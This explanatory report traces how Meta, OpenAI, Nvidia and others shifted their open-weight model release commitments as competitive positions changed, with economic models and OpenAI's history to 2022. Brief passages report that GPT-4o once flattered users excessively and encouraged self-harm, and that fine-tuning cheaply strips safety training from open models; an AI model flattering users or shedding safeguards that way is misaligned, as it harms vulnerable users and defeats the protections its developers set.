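# How AI companies changed their open-weight commitments as their competitive positions changed

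## What releasing a model's weights means, and what counts as a commitment

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. The company that trained it can publish the file for anyone to download and run, or keep it on its own servers and let outsiders use the model remotely. Companies have chosen differently, and several have switched. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued for years that powerful models should be open, kept its best one closed in April 2026, and published a later version of it that October. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released no open model between GPT-2 in 2019 and the two gpt-oss models of August 2025, which came seven months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its strong R1 model. Elon Musk's company xAI, the French firm Mistral, and Baidu and Alibaba in China have all faced the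 same choice.

We need to know what these companies released and what they had said they would do before we can judge whether they acted on principle, out of commercial interest or out of worry about danger.

### What a person can do with the weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's outputs are good, and by the end they hold what the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters laid over an architecture, which is the design that determines how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and a program to run them has a working model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion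 parameters, which fit in the memory of two high-end Apple desktop computers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for the training.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can run it on their own machines, which lets them keep medical or legal records on site. They can study its internal workings, as outside researchers did in safety work on DeepSeek's R1. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, to make it better at tasks such as using a minority language or drafting contracts.

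Fine-tuning works just as well for removing safeguards. A model's refusal to help with a weapon is mostly learned behavior stored in its weights, and further training can remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Some developers also supply separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but a user who has the weights can leave them off. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

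A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's products or servers. Software developers usually reach it through an API, a paid connection: their program sends a request, the owner's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. The weights never move. The owner can therefore check who its customers are, watch for misuse, cut off an account and repair the model for everybody at once. (Closed models are not proof against tampering. Some owners let customers fine-tune through the API, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections that way too. It costs far more, and the owner can close the hole afterwards.)

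Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it.

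### Open weights, open source and the licence

Companies and journalists often call all of this "open source", which is mostly wrong. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Besides the weights, the developer must publish the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe them. The Open Source Initiative applies the same test to the phrase "open source weights", so weights released alone do not qualify, however permissive their licence.

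Meta rejected the definition, and a spokesperson told The Verge that "there is no single open source AI definition". Meta also had a practical reason not to disclose its training data, since publishers and authors were suing it over copyrighted material in the training set. "Open-weight" is the more accurate term for nearly every model in this report, and executives who promise "open source" AI are almost always promising only open weights.

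The licence is separate from the download and can change while the download stays the same. Permissive licences impose few conditions. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), which many software projects use and some AI companies have adopted for their weights, gives everyone a permanent, free right to use, alter, redistribute and sell the work. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent rights the licence gave them. The licence doesn't forbid particular uses or limit the size of the user, and its copyright grant is irrevocable.

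Meta wrote its own, much tighter licence for Llama, its open-weight model series from 2023 to 2025. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires users to display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama's outputs to improve another model and then distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans many uses, including removing safety measures, and gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the models that handle images as well as text. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

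The best-known clause requires a company to ask Meta for a licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta may refuse for any reason. A start-up that passes the limit a year later keeps its rights to that version, so the clause affects only companies that were already that large at release, namely Meta's largest rivals. The clause dates from Llama 2 in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the Llama 2 licence also banned using the model to improve other companies' language models. Meta had dropped that ban by the time of its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) but kept the size limit. Its current Muse Model License also restricts commercial use.

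The Open Source Initiative objected from the start, accusing Meta in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". That seems a fair description of the license. The restrictions hardly matter for most developers, though, and a student or a hospital gets much the same practical use from Llama as from a model under the Apache license.

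### Why a commitment is always about the next model

A company can't recall a model's weights once it has released them. Hosting sites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can keep running and sharing it. The deletion clause in the Llama licence gives Meta a legal claim against a user who breaks the terms, but Meta can't remotely delete that user's copy.

A company has very little left to promise about a model that is already public. Meta does not need to pledge that Llama 4 will stay available, because it could not withdraw the model if it tried. It can, however, keep the next model to itself. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that in October 2026 Meta was publishing one model while keeping a more advanced one, Muse Wonder, proprietary. People who have built on a company's open models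 care a great deal about whether it releases new ones, since the copy they hold will not improve as other models do.

A company that commits to openness makes a promise about models it has not built yet. It cannot know how capable or dangerous those models will be, or whether they will put it ahead of its competitors or behind them.

### Four kinds of statement

Only some of AI companies' hopeful statements about openness were promises. Others were much weaker, but people who accuse a company of having "broken its promise" often treat them all as promises.

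In a **general principle**, a company says what is good without saying what it will do. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", a line Fortune (2025) compared with his more guarded words a year later. The line mentions no model or date, so one closed model does not contradict it. A company breaks a principle by regularly doing the opposite, for instance by keeping one flagship (its most capable model at the time) after another closed while still professing the belief. How many closed flagships that takes is a judgment call. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", in a passage that Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, read as a change of course. This statement is even harder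 to break than the 2024 one, because almost any decision is compatible with being careful.

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg also made a **forecast** that Llama models would "become the most advanced in the industry" starting the following year. Someone whose forecast turns out false hasn't broken their word, unless they made it in bad faith, already knowing or intending otherwise. This exception matters most when a company says it "expects" to open its next model, because it is predicting its own decision and listeners can reasonably hear a promise.

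A **dated promise** names a model and a time. On 10 August 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said it would open the weights of a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 model "in coming weeks". Musk made another such promise in 2025, when he said xAI would open its Grok 3 model in about six months. A company breaks a dated promise if it misses the deadline or releases a lesser model in place of the one it named. Meta released the weights on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after its promise, as the PyTorch project announced in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Its deadline was loose enough that this was reasonably on time. Zuckerberg's statement in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* was vaguer: "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". It names no model or date, so a single small model would satisfy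 it, and Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, the same day.

The last kind is a **policy with stated conditions**, such as Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Sohail's *Meta Has Mentioned In A New Policy Document Titled ‘Frontier AI Framework’* summarised it as saying that the company will not release a highly capable model that carries too much risk. A later version sets thresholds for catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the AI itself. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it said the model had met the thresholds required for release. Meta would break this policy by releasing a model that had failed them, but not by withholding one that had passed, because a policy of this kind limits what a company can release without requiring it to release anything.

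Policies also change, so a fair test has to use the version in force on the day of the release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), for example, announced a "significantly updated" framework in April 2026. A company that loosened a threshold to let a particular model through would have broken the policy in substance, even if the release met its wording. Until recently, only Meta judged whether it had done this. In August 2026, Zuckerberg said an independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether releases meet them.

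### Three explanations

The conviction explanation is that a company releases or withholds weights because of a principle it would follow even when doing so hurts the company. The strategic explanation is that it does whatever helps it against its competitors. The safety explanation is that it decides based on how dangerous it believes the model is.

Companies' own statements rarely settle whether they release weights out of principle or business interest. In his 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future, but he also gave a business reason. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him as saying that Meta had to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". When principle and interest both favor a release, the release isn't evidence for one over the other. Cases where a company's competitive position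 changed but its stated principle did not are more informative.

### Timeline

- 2019: OpenAI releases the weights of GPT-2.
- 18 July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2.
- July 2024: Zuckerberg publishes his letter in favour of open-source AI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- 5 April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it opens.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.
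- 8 April 2026: Meta introduces Muse Spark as a closed model.
- 10 August 2026: Meta releases Muse Glimmer and promises the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark Open.

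## What a company gains and loses by giving its weights away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something it could have charged for through an API. Some companies have good business reasons to do this anyway, and the strength of those reasons depends mostly on what else the company sells.

### Making a complement cheap

Two products are complements if people usually use them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, used this idea in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) to explain why companies spend money on free software. He argued that a company wants the complements of its product to become commodities, meaning interchangeable goods that many sellers offer at close to cost. Microsoft, for example, licensed its PC operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others.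 Other manufacturers copied IBM's computer, prices fell, and each new machine needed an operating system. IBM later funded open-source business software because it was becoming a consulting company, and consultants sell more when the software they work on is cheap.

The essayist Gwern extended the argument to AI in *Laws of Tech*, a long list of such cases. Google, Facebook and Nvidia, which earn their money from advertising or hardware, have released many datasets and trained models. Companies that sell access to a model tend to release less. But Gwern notes that AI helps Google's search engine only until people start asking the AI instead of searching. An advertising company may therefore want cheap models for a while and later find that they compete with its main product.

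It is easy to explain a release as a complement strategy after the fact. Spolsky himself suspected that Netscape had no such plan when it opened the code of its web browser, and that its managers went along with developers who "only coincidentally came up with a scheme which serves their strategy". He also thought that Sun, a computer maker, hated Microsoft too much to think clearly and so hurt itself with Java, which let the same program run on anyone's hardware. A company may therefore benefit from a release it made for other reasons, or harm itself by mistake rather than out of principle.

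### Nvidia's open models

Nvidia, which designs the chips that run much of the world's AI, is the clearest case of a company giving away a complement to what it sells. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president, helps lead its Nemotron series of open models. In *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an Interconnects interview recorded in January 2026, he said the work is "actually a business decision", though it would feel good to call it charity.

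He gave two reasons. Nvidia has to train models to find out what its next chips should do well, because customers such as Meta guard what they learn from their own expensive experiments. It also sells more when more people build things with AI. Only the second is a reason to publish the models, since Nvidia could learn about chip design from models it kept private. The second reason also explains why Nvidia gives away training data and methods along with the weights, which a company that made its money from its models would hesitate to do.

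The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported, from a filing with the US securities regulator, that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. That figure may be too high, because according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, it covers cloud-computing agreements running to 2031, for research and development and for Nvidia's own cloud service. Open models might get only part of the money, but even a small part would be a lot to spend on models that Nvidia gives away.

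Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that Nvidia also wants to avoid depending on a few giant customers, which could design their own chips and cut into its profits. Open models let many smaller companies run AI themselves. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert described Nvidia's ideal as a world in which countless firms produce their own AI output and all need hardware.

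Jensen Huang was the Nvidia executive most associated with this policy. He resigned in November 2026 after a scandal, ending 33 years as chief executive, as Stanciuc reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (2026). Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reproduces a Financial Times passage in which a venture capitalist said that Huang both "stood to gain the most economically" and was personally committed to having many model makers. If the commitment was mostly his, Nvidia should now lose interest. On 1 December it announced another open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027, but this is weak evidence of continued interest because a model due so soon was surely in progress before he left. Lambert expected Nvidia's financial interest to survive Huang's departure but much of the funding to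 end.

Free weights have not made AI cheap to use, either. Someone still has to run the model, and Lambert pointed out that the chip shortage in late 2026 let companies hosting open models charge well above cost. Nvidia sells its chips either way. A company that releases a model to get cheap AI for its own products will have to wait for the shortage to ease.

Amazon rents out computers, so it has a similar interest in other people running models. In late 2026, Lambert and his guest Brand discussed Amazon's surprise model, Ergo, on the Interconnects podcast as part of a wave of American releases.

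### Other reasons to release

A company can deny its rivals revenue by giving its weights away. Netscape let individuals use its browser free but charged businesses. Microsoft then gave Internet Explorer to everyone free, which "undercut that whole business", as Netscape co-founder Jon Mittelhauser recalls in an interview quoted in *Laws of Tech*. In August 2026 Interconnects similarly argued that if Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, the release would badly slow the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling model output. Slower growth also makes it harder for rivals to raise money, a benefit of open release that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mentioned in a 2022 email.

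Giving weights away can help a company make its model the standard. Developers who have written tools for one model are slow to move to another, and the model's maker can use their improvements. A company may also want to stop a rival from owning the standard, which was a theme of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. In the 1980s, the computer maker DEC paid for the X Window System, free software for drawing windows on a screen, because Sun was promoting a proprietary system. Since the software was free to all, manufacturers had to compete on hardware, where DEC was strong.

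**Recruiting.** Researchers build reputations on work that outsiders can see, so a company that publishes its models should find it easier to hire them. The evidence for this is thin. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that the most talented people mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four keep their best models closed. Openness may matter more to a company that can't match their pay or computing power.

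**Winning political support.** In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of technology companies in a public letter on open models. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories appealed to American competitiveness, and it noted that wider use of open models could also raise chip sales. A company with an American open model can present it to politicians as an alternative to Chinese models and as a reason not to restrict open weights. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) noted that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was Nvidia's first open model since Huang had urged Washington to avoid restrictions. According to the Financial Times report, Huang also lobbied against limits on Chinese open models, which is easier to explain by Nvidia's interest in selling chips than by concern for American competitiveness.

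A customer that has spent heavily on fitting a product into its business can't easily switch if the seller raises the price. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that when these setup costs are large, a monopolist can gain by reassuring buyers with a commitment to let competitors in later. When the costs are small, the monopolist can usually earn as much without the commitment.

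An invented example shows how promising to release a model's weights can win a sale. Suppose a model would be worth $100,000 a year to a hospital for two years, ignoring running costs. The hospital expects the seller to charge the full $100,000 in the second year, so it must recover its setup costs in the first. If setup costs $60,000, the hospital will pay at most $40,000 in the first year, and the seller can offer that introductory price. If setup costs $130,000, the hospital would turn the model down even if the first year were free. Now suppose the seller commits to releasing the weights after a year, and the hospital expects other hosts to then offer the model for $10,000. The hospital would keep $90,000 of value in the second year, so even with the $130,000 setup cost it could pay up to $60,000 in the first. The seller could then earn $60,000 instead of nothing. This reasoning applies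 better to a company that promises to open a model later than to one that opens it on launch day, because immediate competition would leave the seller little to earn in the first year.

### When release pays

Stability AI is the standard example of what a company can lose by giving its weights away. It paid for the development of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, and released the weights. *Laws of Tech* recounts that the models transformed the field, but few people wanted Stability's hosting or customisation services. Cheap cloud providers and specialised competitors got the business instead. Midjourney and Adobe kept their image models closed and did well.

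A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let G be what the company gains from releasing a model, with all the motives above put into money. Let R be the revenue it would earn from selling access to its models if it kept this one closed, and let s be the share of R that release would destroy. Release pays if

G > s × R.

(Lost sales also save the cost of serving them, so profit would be more exact than revenue.)

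A hypothetical company that relies on API sales earns $10 billion a year from its models. If it released its flagship, it would lose 60 percent of that revenue, or $6 billion, to cheaper hosts and gain $1 billion in goodwill, recruits and outside improvements, so it should keep the model closed. A second company relies on advertising and earns only $200 million a year from selling access to its models. At the same 60 percent rate, it would lose $120 million and gain the same $1 billion, so it should release its flagship. The two companies could make these opposite choices even if their executives had identical views about openness.

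The API company might still release a small model. If only 2 percent of its revenue comes from customers who would switch to that model, release would cost it $200 million, and a gain of $500 million would justify that. The advertising company might start selling access on a large scale. Once its model revenue reached $3 billion, release would cost it $1.8 billion, and it should close its flagship even if no one there had changed their views.

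Companies can also reduce the sales they lose by releasing weights. They can delay a release until paying customers have moved to a newer model, or write a licence that excludes the largest competitors, as Meta did with Llama. Interconnects describes open-model builders experimenting with licences that claim a share of the revenue from products or hosting. Each restriction also reduces what the company gains from the release, because developers are warier of a model that comes with conditions.

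### When a rival has already released an equally good model

The API company's $6 billion at risk comes from customers who would leave for an equally good model that was free to download. If a rival releases such a model, those customers start leaving anyway. As they leave, the company has less revenue left to lose by releasing its own model. The table shows this change for the same invented company, holding G at $1 billion.

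| Share of at-risk revenue already lost to the rival | Remaining R | s | Further loss from release (s × R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10bn | 60% | $6bn | Stay closed |
| Half | $7bn | 43% | $3bn | Stay closed |
| Nine tenths | $4.6bn | 13% | $0.6bn | Release |
| All | $4bn | 0% | $0 | Release |

Releasing the weights becomes profitable once more than five sixths of the at-risk revenue is gone. The remaining customers are paying for reliability, support or convenience, and would not leave for free weights. If the rival's model is clearly worse, many customers stay and s remains high, so a company with a real lead has much to lose by releasing its weights.

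The rival's release may also shrink G, because a company that wanted cheap models for its own products can now use the rival's, and developers may already have adopted the rival's as their standard. A low s therefore reduces what the company loses by releasing its weights but doesn't give it a reason to release them. The company needs some other reason, such as customers or governments that don't want to rely on the rival's country, or a wish to win developers back before they become used to the rival's models.

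The rule also depends on the company having already trained the model. Paying to train a model only to give it away is much harder to justify. In *What comes next with open models* (March 2026), Lambert wrote that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that most of the work on them came from "hope, principle, or generosity". He cited Meta's Llama as a case where the complement argument was hard to keep acting on. If he is right, the strategic explanation works better for companies that already have a model, or that sell something like Nvidia's chips, than for start-ups that spend investors' money on free models.

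### What each explanation predicts

If the strategic explanation is right, the companies that release weights should mainly be those that sell something other than models or whose models have fallen behind. They should release small and old models more readily than flagships. A company should stop releasing weights when it takes the lead or starts to depend on model sales, and resume when it falls behind, particularly if a rival's open model has already taken its customers.

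If a company releases weights out of conviction, it should keep doing so even when it loses money, and it should release its flagship model too. What rivals do should have little effect on its decisions. A company can sincerely hold a limited principle, such as "open unless dangerous", but it should then define the limit before it has a commercial reason to withhold a particular model.

| Observation | Strategic explanation | Conviction explanation |
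|---|---|---|
| A company with little model revenue releases its models | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| A company releases a model when an equally good open one exists | Predicts it | Predicts it, but also an earlier release |
| A company releases small models and keeps its flagship closed | Predicts it | Counts against it |
| A company closes after taking the lead or starting to sell access | Predicts it | Counts against it |
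| A company keeps releasing its flagship at a large cost in sales | Counts against it | Predicts it |

The top row, which can't separate the two explanations, covers a great deal of what companies actually did, including Meta's early Llama releases.

Keeping a flagship model closed also fits the safety explanation, because a company's most capable model is usually its most dangerous. And a release that hurts the company might simply be a mistake, as Stability's arguably was. The strategic explanation has a larger weakness, which is that nobody outside a company can measure G. After a surprising release, anyone can defend the rule by supposing that the company saw a large hidden gain. For the test to be fair, the prediction has to rest on facts that were public beforehand: how the company earned its money, how its model ranked, and whether a comparable open model already existed.

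### Software companies that closed and reopened

Software companies faced much the same choice before AI companies did, and some of them reversed course twice.

Elastic sells Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of documents, which Amazon also offered to its cloud customers. As Elastic moved more of its development out of open source, Amazon, Netflix and Expedia announced their own distribution in March 2019, according to *Laws of Tech*. In January 2021 Elastic dropped the permissive Apache licence for new versions, blaming Amazon for selling Elastic's work as a service. Amazon took the last Apache version and developed it into a rival product, OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added an open-source licence again. Its founder, Shay Banon, said that Amazon was by then fully invested in its own version and that the confusion between the two products had mostly cleared up.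 He also said the company had never stopped believing in open source.

Redis, which makes a widely used database, reversed its licence change faster. It dropped its permissive licence in March 2024, saying cloud providers profited from its work without paying their share. Within days the Linux Foundation, with backing from Amazon and Google, launched a free version, Valkey. Redis restored an open-source option in May 2025. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said the restriction had worked, in that Amazon and Google now maintained their own version, but had damaged the company's relations with developers.

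The release rule explains both cases fairly well. Each company sold a hosted product and tightened its licence when larger hosts were taking its customers, that is, when s was high. Once a free equivalent existed, the restrictions protected much less and were driving developers away. Both companies then only partly reversed the change, choosing the Affero General Public License, under which anyone who modifies the program and offers it over a network must publish the changes. Large cloud companies tend to avoid this licence, so Elastic and Redis could call their software open source and still keep some protection.

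Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, did the same over a longer period. In 2000 it let other publishers use its core rules for free. Ryan Dancey, the executive behind the plan, expected a shared system to beat competing games and sell more copies of the main rulebook. The plan worked, and the game became the standard. In November 2022 the company tried to impose a tighter licence, but backed down after a coalition of publishers threatened to abandon Wizards' material and defend the old licence in court. *Laws of Tech* treats the episode as a sign of how much this kind of openness depends on economic circumstances, since Wizards would probably not have tried to close the game if opening it had not succeeded so well.

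AI companies can stop releasing their work openly more easily than any of these software companies could. Amazon could keep improving Elasticsearch because it had the source code. Developers who hold an old open-weight model can fine-tune it, but they usually lack the training data and can't afford the computing to build its successor. An AI company that stops releasing weights therefore faces little competition from its own earlier models. The pressure to reopen has to come from another company that trains a competitive model and releases its weights.

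## OpenAI, 2015 to 2024: from open publication to closed models

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015. Their main reason was that they did not want Google to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Altman had suggested the project to Musk that May, in an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought they could structure it "so that the tech belongs to the world".

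### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, quoted in Fortune (2015), OpenAI said that as a non-profit it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents. Encouraging publication still allowed OpenAI to decide against publishing particular work.

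The founders made a more formal statement in the certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created OpenAI. It said the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as quoted by OpenAI (2025) in a motion against Musk's lawsuit. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to say only that it would seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit. Two months later it began selling access to its technology through an API, which is a form of distribution.

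People often remember these statements as stronger than they were. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, for example, describes a founding commitment to open source that would let others use OpenAI's models, code and research freely. The certificate supports only a general principle with an escape clause.

OpenAI made a firmer commitment in an early mission statement, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers: "We will not keep information private for private benefit." OpenAI added that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private when there were safety concerns. This comes close to a policy with stated conditions, because it allows secrecy for safety but not for private benefit. It is the best of the early statements to test OpenAI's later decisions against.

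In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of its principles, OpenAI said it was then publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. The Charter did not mention competition as a possible reason for publishing less.

### The January 2016 email

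The founders had privately discussed becoming less open almost from the start. A few weeks after the launch, someone warned Musk, citing a blog post, that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Sutskever responded in an email to Musk and Altman on 2 January 2016. He wrote that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI, in which case publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

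*OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the founders got closer to building AI. Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruiting in the short and perhaps medium term. Musk replied, "Yup."

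TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that OpenAI's openness "was mostly a recruiting tactic". Sutskever gave roughly the same reason for sharing in the short term, but he cited safety as the reason for closing later, which critics who quote his email tend to omit. Musk also stressed recruitment in another early email, which OpenAI later published. He worried about the progress of Google's DeepMind and urged his colleagues to find the best people in the world and "do whatever it takes to bring them on board".

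The email is evidence against the explanation that OpenAI shared its research out of conviction, at least for two of the founders. People who share research on principle don't usually plan to stop once they have finished hiring. But it is only one short message, and others at OpenAI may have cared about openness for its own sake. People who joined or donated in the early years had no way of knowing about the email, because OpenAI published it only in March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit.

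### GPT-2: a delay for safety

OpenAI first held back a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs and stay more or less on topic, which was new at the time. OpenAI said it was worried that people might use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

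The safety explanation does well here. OpenAI gave its reason in advance and had no product based on GPT-2 to protect. It then released the model within the year, which a company looking for an excuse to close would hardly have done. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and they were right that GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, but nobody knew that in February. (By August, two graduate students had also built and published their own copy of the full model. After that OpenAI had little to gain by holding on to the original, whatever its motive.)

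### GPT-3 and the Microsoft contract

While it was releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI was also changing how it funded its work. In 2015 it announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but according to its court filing, it received about $133 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would need far more capital than donors would give. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns.

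Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary in July 2019. Under a joint agreement signed at the time, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which the model could not be open source. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed these terms among the undisputed facts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). OpenAI had therefore agreed to keep a model closed about nine months before it removed the open-source clause from its certificate, and the agreement applied whatever anyone at OpenAI believed about openness or danger.

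In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

In May 2020, OpenAI published a detailed paper about GPT-3 but did not release the weights. In June, it began selling access to the model through its first commercial API. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API: sales would help pay for research, few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off people who misused it.

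All three reasons were sound, but only the concerns about money and misuse were reasons to withhold the weights. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters took up around 350 gigabytes, far more than a home computer could hold in memory, so most people did get more from the API than they would have got from the weights. That was a reason to offer an API, but OpenAI could have done so and published the weights too.

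News broke in September 2020 that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, presumably the model meant in the 2019 agreement. Musk wrote publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The following month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai", according to notes of a meeting at Microsoft. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and, according to Musk's lawyers, replaced its licence to a single model with the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, apart from AGI.

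### What stayed open

OpenAI released no open-weight language models between GPT-2 and the gpt-oss models of 2025, but it did release weights for other kinds of models. In January 2021 it released weights for CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. On the same day it announced DALL-E, which generated images from captions, but kept that model closed. In September 2022 it released Whisper, which transcribes speech, under a permissive licence, saying it hoped developers would add voice interfaces to more applications.

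OpenAI earned its money from generated text and, later, generated images. CLIP and Whisper did neither, so it had few sales to lose by giving them away. Whisper may even have been a complement, since people who can turn speech into text have more use for a language model. (Or OpenAI's researchers may simply have wanted people to use their work.)

CLIP helped one of OpenAI's competitors. Stability AI's first Stable Diffusion models, released in August 2022, used part of CLIP to interpret the user's prompt and could do much of what DALL-E did.

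### The email and texts of 2022

Private messages made public through Musk's lawsuit show that Stability's success worried OpenAI's leaders. The messages are the most direct record of any AI company discussing why it might release weights.

On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about "extensive discussions around open source strategy". He wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". In general, he wrote, this would help discourage others "from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from the court exhibit.

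Suppose a start-up had asked investors in late 2022 to fund an open model as good as GPT-3. If OpenAI had already given one away, the start-up would have needed a clearly better model to attract any users, and that model would have cost more to train. Some investors would have declined, which would have protected OpenAI's more advanced models from start-ups that might otherwise have caught up.

OpenAI also had very little to lose from the plan. GPT-3 was more than two years old, and former director Helen Toner testified that OpenAI had shown its board GPT-4 that summer. OpenAI's revenue was also small. Musk's lawyers said that Microsoft was asking it to reach $100 million in sales to secure the next investment. In the release rule, s × R was small and Altman expected a useful G.

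An open model of GPT-3's class already existed. A large group of volunteers and researchers had released BLOOM that summer, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *An OpenAI Story* calls it "GPT-3's open-source match". But BLOOM was as big as GPT-3, so hardly anyone could run it at home. Altman was proposing to release a comparable model that people could run at home before Stability did. About two weeks after he expressed his concern about funding, Stability announced that it had raised $101 million.

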